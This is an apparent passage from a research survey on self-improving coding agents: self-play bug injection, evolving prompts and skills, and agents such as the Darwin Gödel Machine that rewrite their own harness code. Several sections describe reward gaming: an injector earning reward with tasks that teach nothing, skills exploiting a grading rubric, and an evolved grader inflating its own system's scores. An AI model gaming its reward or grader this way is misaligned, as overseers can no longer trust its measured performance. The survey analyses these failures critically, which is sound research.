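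Training only the injector made the model worse at solving issues. Training only the solver, on valid bugs saved from earlier self-play, helped less than full self-play. New bugs from the current model were therefore more useful than a fixed collection, although feedback about their difficulty added little.

Results also depended on how the injector made bugs. Without detailed instructions, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and these gave the weakest results. Instructing it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. Mixing such removals with bugs made by undoing past changes from the project's history worked best.

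### Correctness inherited from the repository

People wrote the original code and the tests it passes, so the injector doesn't have to decide what the software should do. A change counts as a bug if it makes those tests fail, and a repair counts as correct if they pass again. The agent chooses which tests to use and writes the script and parser, but the expected results come from the repository. The history-based bugs also reuse people's work, since they undo changes developers once made.

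SSR therefore removes the need for people to prepare training tasks, but still needs working software with good tests. On a project without tests, the injector could not show that it had broken anything. If the tests are weak, a wrong repair can earn full reward. The agent also practises only behaviour the software already had. It may learn a great deal by rebuilding a missing feature, but someone else decided what the feature should do.

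Self-play led to superhuman performance in chess and Go, but Wei and colleagues argue against expecting the same here just from longer training. A chess player can win only by playing better, whereas an injector can earn a high reward with tasks that teach nothing. For example, it could add code that fails at random three quarters of the time, then scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find that code. The solver would succeed about a quarter of the time whatever it did, and that success rate is close to ideal for the injector.

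A less extreme injector could set only one narrow kind of task. If the solver often failed at long multiplication, for example, the injector could keep making the numbers longer. This argument is theoretical, and a real injector may never find such strategies. But because of it, Wei and colleagues recommend limited self-play, in which the injector stays close to its original instructions and works from a large and varied collection of real code.

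### When most invented bugs teach nothing

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often invented bugs are useful for training. The student model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, made a group of four attempts at each bug. Every attempt failed in 47 of the 63 groups, every attempt passed in three, and the results were mixed in 13. This means that 50 of the 63 groups (79%) provided no training signal for GRPO. Most of the useful bugs came from a few of the original issues.

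The shortage is sometimes less severe. In a separate comparison using bugs based on the project's 101 training issues, 49% of groups had mixed results with four attempts and 55% with eight. More attempts help but use more compute.

SWE-growth addresses the shortage by adding a teacher, a second model that attempts the same bugs. The main teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solves 38.5% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 27.7% for the student. Given four attempts at each of the 47 bugs the student had failed to solve, the teacher solved 17 at least once. If the student fails all four attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least two, the student trains on the teacher's repairs. The student then tries the selected bugs again, and those it solves in only some attempts are used for GRPO training if the teacher still does better. The injector earns a reward when its bug proves useful at either stage.

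The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Pro tasks solved, averaged over three evaluations. The warm-up trained the student on successful runs by another model, Kimi K3.

| Method | After warm-up | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-only self-play | 28.2 | 28.6 | 29.1 |
| Self-play with teacher's repairs | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| SWE-growth | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.7 |

Student-only self-play, a version of SSR, finished 1.4 points above the original score of 27.7%, and the warm-up accounted for 0.5 of those points. Repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of more than one point, so there is little evidence that self-play alone helped. SWE-growth's 4.0-point gain is much clearer, but it isn't bootstrapping, because a stronger teacher model supplied many of the solutions. Training on the teacher's solutions to about 6,800 existing tasks, without self-play, reached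 30.8%. SWE-growth's main advantage over this approach was needing far fewer initial tasks.

A teacher model may help a student even if it is no better overall. In one experiment, the teacher solved 192 of 688 tasks, while the student solved 195 before training and 208 after. The two models solved different sets of tasks, so each could learn from the other. The gain of 13 tasks may be partly luck, though, because many individual results change from one run to the next.

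The weak result for student-only self-play doesn't refute SSR's much larger gain on the same benchmark. The student is effectively a smaller model, using only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, whereas Code World Model uses all 32 billion. The experiment was also much smaller. Self-play started from 101 issues, and SWE-growth made only 364 attempts to inject bugs in total. Its first full round made five weight updates from demonstrations and nine from reinforcement learning, while SSR trained for 150 much larger steps on about 2.5 billion tokens.

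Liang and colleagues built the student-only baseline themselves, so it may differ from the original in ways that affected the result. They also ran SWE-growth with more initial tasks, which raised its best score only slightly, from 32.0% with 101 tasks to 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000.

### Aiming tasks at the model's weaknesses

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also reimplemented SSR, and its result falls between these two. The study used Qwen3.5-9B and gave each method 12,000 validated tasks in each of three iterations. The table compares the gains from student-only self-play in the three studies.

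| Study | Model | Scale of training | Gain on Verified (points) | Gain on Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Code World Model, 32 billion | 2.5 billion tokens | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 36,000 tasks | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion (3 billion active) | 101 initial issues | not tested | 1.4 |

The second study supports the claim that bug injection can improve an agent, though the gain was less than half that in the original study. The pattern fits the idea that self-play needs a lot of training, but the models, starting points and implementations all differ, so the table can't establish the cause.

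Socratic-SWE tries to make better tasks by studying the solver's previous runs. A language model summarises recurring mistakes and successful methods, and the task generator uses these summaries to create bugs in real repositories. Each task must be well formed, refer to files that exist, run reliably and have at least one valid repair.

The generator's reward for a task depends on what the solver would learn from it. The system calculates the task's gradient, which is the direction in which training on the task would change the solver's weights, and the average gradient for a set of trusted tasks. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is close to 1 if the task would change the weights in the same direction as the trusted tasks, about 0 if it is unrelated to them, and close to −1 if it would have the opposite effect.

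The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after each iteration, starting from 42.6%.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, adapted | 44.2 | 45.0 | 44.4 | – | – |
| SSR, reimplemented | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 |
| Socratic-SWE | 46.2 | 48.4 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 52.0 |

Both SSR and Socratic-SWE had almost stopped improving by the fifth iteration. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of repositories, which offered fewer and fewer new weaknesses to target. Absolute Zero's decline of three tasks out of 500 could be chance.

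Socratic-SWE's lead over SSR is larger, at 3.4 points after three iterations, and it also led on three other benchmarks. The summaries seem to be important, because the score fell to 46.2% without them. The 9-billion-parameter model could write them itself with little loss, scoring 49.8%. But the system also used trusted tasks from an existing benchmark, BeyondSWE, as an outside check on which bugs are worth practising. Xiao and colleagues didn't test the system without these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on them.

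### Drift away from real bugs

A bug can be valid and suitably difficult without resembling anything a programmer would write. Tests can't detect this because they show only that the code fails. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied the problem with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and short Python functions. The injector could make any edit that caused a test to fail. During training, its bugs became harder and the solver got better at fixing them. But the solver's success on more realistic bugs rose at first and later fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

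Choi and colleagues tried to prevent this drift with 900 reference bugs. They sometimes gave the solver a reference bug instead of an invented one, and rewarded the injector for edits that resembled the reference bugs. To measure resemblance, a separate model converted each edit into a list of numbers, which the system compared with the lists for the most similar reference edits.

The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on 127 held-out tasks. Each task had four broken versions from different sources, so the specifications and tests were the same in every column.

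| Training | Written by people | Model code edited by people | Qwen-7B errors | gpt-oss-20b errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| People's bugs as references | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Models' errors as references | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| All four kinds as references | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

On average, using all four kinds raised the success rate from 29.1% to 36.1%. Adding reference bugs to the solver's training without changing the injector's reward gave 29.5%, and changing only the reward gave 30.9%, so the two methods worked much better together. As few as 50 reference bugs produced some benefit.

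Most of the gain was on errors made by models. On bugs written by people, the difference between 63.7% and 65.0% is only one or two tasks. Annotators deliberately inserted these bugs into correct programs, so they are not entirely natural. The study is good evidence that self-play can drift away from other kinds of bugs, but weaker evidence about the mistakes programmers make by accident. It also doesn't show that SSR drifts in the same way, since SSR works with whole repositories and bases some of its bugs on past changes.

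### Self-play with a proof checker

Formal verification removes one weakness of these systems, that a wrong program can pass the tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied it to self-play with Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. A proposer writes a formal specification, and a solver writes a program together with the hints Verus needs to prove that the program meets the specification.

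The solver attempts each specification ten times, and training keeps at most one verified solution. The proposer's weights don't change. Instead, its prompt contains 12 earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success rate, and an instruction to write a new one at a chosen level.

The loop's 274 initial specifications came from *AlphaVerus* (2024), which describes a system for translating verified programs from Dafny, another language for formal verification, into Verus. AlphaVerus generates candidate translations, searches for ways to repair those that fail, and critiques the results. Successful translations become examples for the next round. People wrote the original problems, so this system is closer to reusing human work in a new language than to inventing tasks.

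Self-play added a good deal to this collection. The table shows the percentage of problems a 3-billion-parameter model solved in two other sets rewritten for Verus, after training on the translated problems.

| Method | MBPP, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@10 | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without new problems | 11.0 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| Self-play | 25.3 | 41.5 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
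| Self-play without checking solutions | 11.3 | 28.9 | 7.8 | 16.4 |

The new problems helped only when the solver learned from solutions verified as correct. Variety also mattered, as pass@1 on MBPP fell to 20.3% when the proposer always saw the same examples. Removing the difficulty labels lowered it only to 23.0%, a change that was not statistically significant. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, since the solver succeeded 55% of the time on problems labeled easy and 36% of the time on those labeled hard. As in SSR, feedback about difficulty helped less than one might expect.

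The remaining weakness is the specification. Before using a new specification, the system runs Verus on it without a program, but this mainly shows that it is well formed. Suppose the proposer wants a function that finds the largest number in a list. The specification must require that no number in the list exceeds the result and that the result is in the list. If the proposer omits the second condition, a program that always returns the largest integer the computer can represent will pass for every list.

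Faulty specifications matter less during training than in use. An invented specification has no user behind it, so a program that meets an odd one can still be useful practice in writing proofs. But too many faulty ones would waste training on trivial programs. This practice also gives the agent no feedback on whether it has understood what a user wants, which it needs to do when it later turns a vague bug report into a specification.

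## Evolving prompts, workflows and stored skills

Self-play changes an agent by training its model, which requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power. An agent can also change without new weights, as the agents in Self-Harness did by editing their own harnesses. Such edits take little computing power, and developers can read them. Zhou and colleagues treat changes to notes and skills as the shallowest kind, since each note or skill is usually easy to edit separately, whereas a new control flow can affect many more decisions.

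### How SEW changes a workflow

*SEW* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applied a method called Self-Evolving Workflow to short programming problems. A workflow here is a series of agents that all run on the same model but have different prompts, each passing its output to the next.

SEW gives the model a short description of the benchmark and a sample workflow, and the model writes a workflow for that kind of problem. The model then rewrites this workflow following a "mutation prompt", a general instruction for producing a variant. The new version may use different agents or run them in a different order. Finally, the model rewrites each agent's prompt.

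Two of the resulting designs did best. In the task-parsing workflow, one agent summarises the problem and another writes a program from the summary. In the code-rewriting workflow, one agent writes a program, a second labels it 1 if it should meet the requirements and pass the sample test or 0 if not, and a third rewrites programs labelled 0.

There are four ways of rewriting an agent's prompt a. Let F(x | y) be the text the model produces when it rewrites x by following instruction y, and let m be a mutation prompt. "Direct" evolution applies m once or twice:

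first order: a′ = F(a | m)

second order: a″ = F(F(a | m) | m).

"Hyper" evolution first produces a new mutation prompt and then applies it:

zero order: a′ = F(a | F(d | k))

first order: a′ = F(a | F(m | h)).

Here d is the task description, k is general advice on how to think, and h is an instruction for rewriting mutation prompts. Hyper evolution therefore changes part of the improver, the mechanism that modifies the agent. But SEW has no step to identify and keep the best new mutation prompts, so the improver changes but does not necessarily get better.

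### A prompt before and after

The code-writing agent in the task-parsing workflow started with an ordinary prompt that described it as a proficient Python programmer, instructed it to write code from a colleague's summary, and included the line "You will NOT return anything except for the program."

The evolved prompt opens with a discussion of how creative people approach "a mutation question". Some of its advice is sensible, such as handling invalid input, considering zero and negative numbers, and dividing code into functions. But it also includes a complete program for squaring a list of numbers, which is unrelated to the agent's task, and it drops the original instruction to return only the program.

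Other prompts changed even more strangely. The summarising agent's prompt became a request for a science-fiction story about a floating city above a dying Earth. The reviewer's prompt became a description of a program that generates ideas for art, and it didn't include an instruction to label code 1 or 0. The model seems to have treated the mutation prompt as a creative writing task. Yet Liu and colleagues present these as the improved prompts for the two best workflows.

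The model probably did not diagnose and fix the faults in the old prompts. The scores may have risen because of the general advice, or because the model could now reason in writing before giving its program. Testing equally long prompts filled with other irrelevant text would help separate these explanations.

### Five ways to write down a workflow

A model can edit a workflow only if the workflow exists as text, so Liu and colleagues compared five notations: Python, pseudo-code, YAML, BPMN and CoRE. YAML is a common format for configuration files, and BPMN is a standard for describing business processes. CoRE uses numbered steps in nearly ordinary language, and each step names the next. The table shows how many rewritten workflows were valid and how many then produced executable Python.

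| Notation | Valid (%) | Produced executable code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BPMN | 87.3 | 47.3 |
| CoRE | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Python | 87.3 | 29.1 |
| YAML | 78.2 | 47.3 |
| Pseudo-code | 52.7 | 36.4 |

Nearly all the valid CoRE workflows produced code, compared with a third of the valid Python ones. One failed Python workflow ended with the reviewer, so its final output was a review instead of a program. Another included a "fortune telling agent" whose input did not match anything the previous agent produced. CoRE may prevent some of these mistakes by making the order of steps explicit. The comparison shows which notation the model can edit without breaking the workflow, but not which leads to the best programs.

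### SEW's results and the choice of the best variant

The table shows pass@1 for two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step. PromptBreeder evolves prompts and is the source of SEW's mutation prompts. ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs. AFlow has no LiveCodeBench result because it got stuck running programs with infinite loops.

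| Method | GPT-4o mini: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Gemini: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80.2 | 63.4 | 38.0 | 79.8 | 61.0 | 36.7 |
| Chain of thought | 87.2 | 68.3 | 40.1 | 86.7 | 68.3 | 39.8 |
| PromptBreeder | 90.9 | 83.2 | 45.9 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 44.8 |
| ADAS | 88.8 | 73.0 | 42.5 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 43.3 |
| AFlow | 91.6 | 83.9 | – | 89.3 | 70.0 | – |
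| SEW | 92.1 | 84.1 | 50.9 | 89.9 | 74.1 | 47.8 |

With GPT-4o mini, SEW scored 12.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the model alone. About two thirds of this gain came from evolving the prompts, which raised the task-parsing workflow's score from 42.3% to 50.9%. Evolving the prompts also raised the code-rewriting workflow's score from 40.1% to 46.8%. Liu and colleagues tested each method of rewriting prompts with five random mutation prompts. Results varied less with hyper evolution, but second-order direct evolution sometimes reached higher top scores.

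SEW's algorithm does not measure whether a variant is better, and the model receives no test results or record of failed attempts when it generates one. The researchers chose the best variant afterwards, by trying all the mutation prompts with all five notations and comparing performance on the benchmarks' tests.

For LiveCodeBench, Liu and colleagues set aside 100 problems for validation and 300 for testing. The model saw only a description of the benchmark while evolving the workflow, so no test problem influenced the text of a mutation. But the paper does not specify whether the researchers chose the best variant by its validation score or its test score. They evidently chose separately for each benchmark, because SEW's HumanEval score with GPT-4o mini comes from the code-rewriting workflow and its other two scores from the task-parsing one. If they used test scores, the test problems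 influenced which workflow they chose, so those problems were not fully unseen.

Random variation in the model's output would not alone explain the gain over GPT-4o mini. The model wrote ten programs for each of 300 problems, so if pass@1 averages over all of them, the standard error from this variation is less than one point. But SEW's leads of 0.5 and 0.2 points over AFlow could easily be chance.

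Some of the gain may also come from extra computation. On LiveCodeBench, the task-parsing workflow used 57% more tokens than the model alone, and the code-rewriting workflow used 92% more. (The table of token counts labels the single-model row "Claude Opus 4.6", but its caption and the accompanying text name GPT-4o mini.)

SEW is good evidence that a fixed model can do much better with different text around it, and that the model can write this text. But it doesn't show that the model can tell which text is better. It is also doubtful that SEW counts as self-evolution under Zhou and colleagues' criteria, which require changes to come from coding experience. No evolved workflow went on to produce a better successor, so SEW provides no evidence of bootstrapping.

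### Turning past attempts into skills

Stored skills do use experience. A skill here is a reusable set of instructions that the agent, or a helper model, writes after earlier attempts. *CODESKILL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to manage skills for a separate coding agent, whose weights stayed fixed.

Each skill has a title, a description of when to apply it and a list of instructions. Some skills cover a whole kind of task, while others cover a single event such as an error message. For example, one skill covers a failure in Maven, a tool for building Java projects, where a build needs a package of test code that does not exist yet. An agent might retry the build with the tests switched off, but this often prevents Maven from creating the missing package. The skill includes a warning against this and instructions to create and install the package, check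 that it is there, and rerun the failed command.

The manager reads the records of past attempts and writes a skill, or writes nothing if it finds no reusable lesson. It can later revise a skill based on new attempts. The manager compares each new or revised skill with similar ones, then adds it, merges it with an existing skill or drops it. When the agent starts a task or meets an error, a semantic search adds the most relevant skills to its prompt.

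The manager first learned by imitating 12,856 decisions by GPT-5.4-mini. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each skill it wrote according to

reward = 0.25 × quality + alignment × (score with skill − average score without it).

GPT-5.4-mini rated the skill's quality and its alignment, which is how closely the agent followed it, each from 0 to 1. The task's own tests scored the agent's attempts. Suppose the agent solves a task in one of four attempts without the skill and in its only attempt with it. The measured gain is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If quality is 0.8 and alignment is 0.6, the reward is 0.2 for quality plus 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for the gain, or 0.65 in total. If the agent ignores the skill completely, alignment is 0 and the skill gets no credit for the success.

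A single attempt is a noisy measure because it will sometimes succeed even when the skill is useless. The measured gain is also used to train only the writing, revising and merging of skills. The reward for decisions to add or drop a skill is based entirely on GPT-5.4-mini's judgement.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the coding agent passed using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. EnvBench tests whether an agent can set up a project's software environment, and Terminal-Bench 2 consists of command-line tasks.

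| Skill manager | EnvBench, Python | EnvBench, Java | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.98 | 27.10 | 57.33 | 25.88 | 29.32 |
| Untrained 4-billion model | 4.65 | 30.84 | 58.67 | 24.71 | 29.72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.63 | 36.45 | 64.67 | 28.24 | 35.25 |
| CODESKILL, imitation only | 13.95 | 35.51 | 64.00 | 24.71 | 34.54 |
| CODESKILL, full training | 18.60 | 38.32 | 68.00 | 36.47 | 40.35 |

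The average gives the 43 Python repositories as much weight as the 150 SWE-bench issues, but this makes little difference. Over all 385 tasks, the agent passed 182 with CODESKILL and 140 without skills. The manager never trained on Terminal-Bench 2, so the gain there suggests its ability to write useful skills is fairly general. The manager also helped a different coding agent, based on GPT-5.4-mini, whose average rose from 21.80% to 31.62%.

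Merging and dropping skills reduced the collection from 1,252 to 676. The agent passed about as many tasks with the smaller collection (182) as with the larger one (179), so the main benefit was a shorter list.

The skills came from the test tasks. The agent worked through the test set twice while the manager wrote and revised skills, then a third time for the final score. On each task, Li and colleagues excluded any skill derived from that task, so the agent could not simply reuse its earlier solution. But it still benefited from earlier attempts at other tasks in the same benchmark, which an agent new to a project would not have. Li and colleagues did not test the case where tasks arrive one after another, which they leave to future work.

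### Skills that fit only their training tasks

Other studies have found that skills often help much less. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, cite a benchmark on which model-written skills brought no average gain, while human-curated skills brought a gain of 16.2 points. They blame letting skills accumulate without limit, which makes retrieval less accurate, and argue for revising or retiring skills based on their results.

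Evolved skills can also generalise poorly. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) compared six methods on six benchmarks, keeping the test tasks hidden until each method had chosen its final skill. Of 21 skills that improved results on their training tasks, only five kept the whole improvement on the test tasks. Each round changes the skill to fix the latest failures, so after many rounds it can become a list of special cases. *SkillZip* (2026) found that five rounds made skills 3.1 to 6.7 times as long on three benchmarks.

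A skill can also fail when another model uses it. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol scored 62.0 on a question-answering test without a skill, but only 13.6 with one optimised on a smaller model. The skill led GPT-5.6-sol to fill the answer field with a worksheet for extracting facts.

On a test of factual knowledge, no skill changed accuracy. According to the paper, this is because the agent's past attempts contain no facts that the model lacks. Coding agents are better placed to learn from past attempts, because the record of a failed Maven build, for example, can contain facts about Maven that the model did not know.

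### How a faulty skill leads to others

Faulty skills can affect the writing of later ones. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that attempts a set of tasks, writes skills from the results and keeps all of them in its prompt for the next round. If M is the collection of skills and S the new ones, then

M_r = M_{r−1} ∪ G(S_r),

where G is a gate that decides which new skills to admit. Without a gate, G admits everything. Since the agent writes S_r with M_{r−1} in its prompt, it can copy a mistake from an old skill into a new one.

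The agent, built on the model Hy3, started with three hand-written skills and solved 46% of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The table shows the results of five rounds with and without a gate.

| Round | No gate: tasks solved (%) | No gate: skills | Gate: tasks solved (%) | Gate: skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 35 | 52 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 15 |
| 3 | 62 | 105 | 62 | 25 |
| 4 | 52 | 141 | 68 | 30 |
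| 5 | 50 | 179 | 72 | 37 |

Removing the faulty skills afterwards recovered little of the lost performance. In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version-control program, led to two more in the next round, for merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the first skill, the other two continued to cause failures. Deleting eight harmful skills from the final collection recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round 3. Also deleting the skills derived from them recovered 6.7 points in total.

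A system that saves old versions could restore the collection from round 3 and return to 62%, losing only what it had learned since. Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is too strong for such a system. Their result does show that deleting the items that most obviously caused the damage is not enough to repair it.

The gate tests each skill before the agent can use it. A program first checks the skill's format. The agent then attempts 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, and the skill fails if it lowers the success rate. A model also reviews the skill for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Skills that pass can still conflict, for example if one recommends installing packages system-wide and another recommends a separate environment. A final step therefore builds the collection one skill at a time, keeping each skill only if it raises the collection's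 success rate.

The steps that measured performance contributed most to the final score. Removing the individual trials lowered it by 10 points and removing the final selection lowered it by 8, compared with 4 for the model's review and 2 for the format check. Both measurement steps rely on Terminal-Bench's own checking programs, so the gate is an outside check. It is coarse because each of the 14 tasks is worth about seven percentage points.

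The exact figures are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide, and the fall from 62% to 50% is a difference of six tasks. Shang and colleagues argue that chance could not produce such different trends, but another series of rounds might well peak at a different point or fall less. The scores in the table are also for the same tasks that supplied the skills. On 25 new tasks, the gated collection raised Hy3's score from 32% to 44%, or three more tasks. It raised four other models' scores by 8 to 16 points.

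Even the ungated collection helped on a set of 200 short problems that each require a single command. It raised the score from 57.5% to 65.5%, while the gated collection raised it to 69.0%. Shang and colleagues suggest that faulty skills do more damage on longer tasks, where the agent uses more of them.

### An evaluator that changes along with the skills

This kind of gate needs a reliable score, which many tasks lack. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to evolve the score as well. Their system, Double Ratchet, builds a metric from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. It searches for a combination of detectors that agrees with a reference set of ten items and with a consensus over unlabelled outputs. A separate reference set, which the search never uses, serves as an audit. A second loop uses the metric to create, revise and retire skills.

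The researchers tested Double Ratchet on Python problems, database queries and reports with no reference answer. On held-out tasks, the skill loop using Double Ratchet's evolved metric achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same loop achieved with correct answers or the best available scoring rubric.

This success depended on the reference items. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on them, the metric collapsed into a "vacuous detector". Such a metric distinguishes good output from bad no better than one that passes everything, so its J is zero and selecting skills by it achieves nothing. Consensus presumably can't prevent the collapse, because a metric that approves every output is perfectly consistent. Removing the process for revising and retiring components did not cause a collapse.

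The safeguards did not stop some evolved skills from exploiting the scoring rubric in the report-writing task. An independent judge caught the problem, and adding one detector fixed the metric. A judge that took account of the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. The outside check can therefore be very small, as it was for ZeroCoder, but Double Ratchet did not work without one.

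*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a system that also evolves its evaluators, has a similar dependence on outside judgement. One of the changes to its grader of mathematical proofs made the grader's scores match human grades more closely. The evolved grader then became part of the panel that scored the system's own proofs. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), the evolved proof-writer scored 4.03 without that grader on the panel, against 4.08 for a human-engineered system, so its apparent lead had come from its own grader.

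## Agents that rewrite their own source code

A coding agent can change its harness as well as its prompts and skills, because the harness is an ordinary program. The agent can edit the source code to rebuild its tools or reorder its working steps, then run the new version. It then needs a way to decide which changes to keep. The oldest proposal is to require a proof that each change is beneficial.

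### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program interacts with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can start as any standard learning algorithm. Another part, the proof searcher, tries possible rewrites paired with possible proofs until it finds a valid proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is. The program then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

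Utility is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ],

where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of the machine's life. To prove anything about u, the machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment, and its rewards and costs. The costs include the time it spends searching for proofs.

The proof has to show that changing the code now is better than waiting, because a machine that left its code alone would go on searching and might find an even better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources. But the machine may never make one. It has to ignore improvements it can't prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Limits on time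 and memory rule out many more improvements.

The Gödel machine finds its own proofs, but people supply the axioms and the definition of utility. Nobody knows how to write suitable axioms for an agent built on a language model. Even a change that seems bound to help, such as adding a testing tool, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). Proving that the tool helps would require predicting how the model will respond to it on tasks the model has not yet attempted. The paper's system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), therefore makes the change and measures the result on a benchmark.

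### How the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a new version

DGM starts with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration then has six steps:

1. Choose a parent. DGM picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. Read the logs. The parent's model examines records of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks.
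3. Propose a feature. The model describes one improvement to the agent, in the form of a programming task.
4. Edit the code. The parent carries out this task on its own source code, which produces a child.
5. Test the child. It attempts ten benchmark tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the top two goes on to 200 tasks in total.
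6. Keep the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker versions lets DGM recover from an unpromising change. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage at iteration 4.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

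Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran DGM for 80 iterations each on SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the changes to the agents' code and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark is expected because the search picked the best of many noisy scores, and the top-scoring agent has usually benefited from luck as well as ability. The 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified may be somewhat too high for the same reason, since it also comes from tasks that guided the search.

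Many of the changes were sensible engineering. The new agents could view a file by line numbers and replace a single piece of text, whereas the first agent had to rewrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. Making several attempts uses more computation per task, so part of the gain might disappear under the common budget that Zhou and colleagues require when comparing two agents.

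Two further experiments each removed one part of DGM. In one, the original agent made every modification, so better agents never modified themselves. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other removed the archive, so each version had to build on the latest one that still worked, and a bad change made later improvements harder. The full system beat both alternatives on both benchmarks. The first comparison matters more for bootstrapping because it suggests that agents that were better at coding also made better changes to agents.

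The improvements also worked with other models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, replacing the original harness with the evolved one raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. With the original harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, so that harness was probably keeping it from using ability it already had.

Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the 30.7% solved by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent evolved on them may be less likely to develop good tools for working in a large repository.

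One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Most of the money goes to testing. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which describes a related system whose agents share experience, puts the cost of running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $370. It estimates that a full run of either system costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

DGM's agents wrote every change to their own code, but the evidence for keeping or building on a change came from benchmark tests that people wrote. People also designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could edit neither. The model's weights stayed fixed, so DGM improved only the harness around the model.

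### SICA and its scoring rule

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a similar system, SICA, built at about the same time. SICA also keeps an archive, but the best agent so far always makes the next change. Its starting agent was more elaborate than DGM's and could hand work to sub-agents. An overseer model checked progress every 30 seconds and could stop an agent that was stuck.

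SICA defines "best" by a formula that combines success with cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds).

Costs above $10 count as $10, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its total. An agent that solves a problem for $2 in 120 seconds gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. An agent that gave up at once on every problem would get 0.5, the same as one that solved every problem but spent $10 and nearly all the allowed time on each. Nothing suggests that SICA's agents exploited this, but the comparison shows how much a self-improving system depends on a scoring rule that people wrote.

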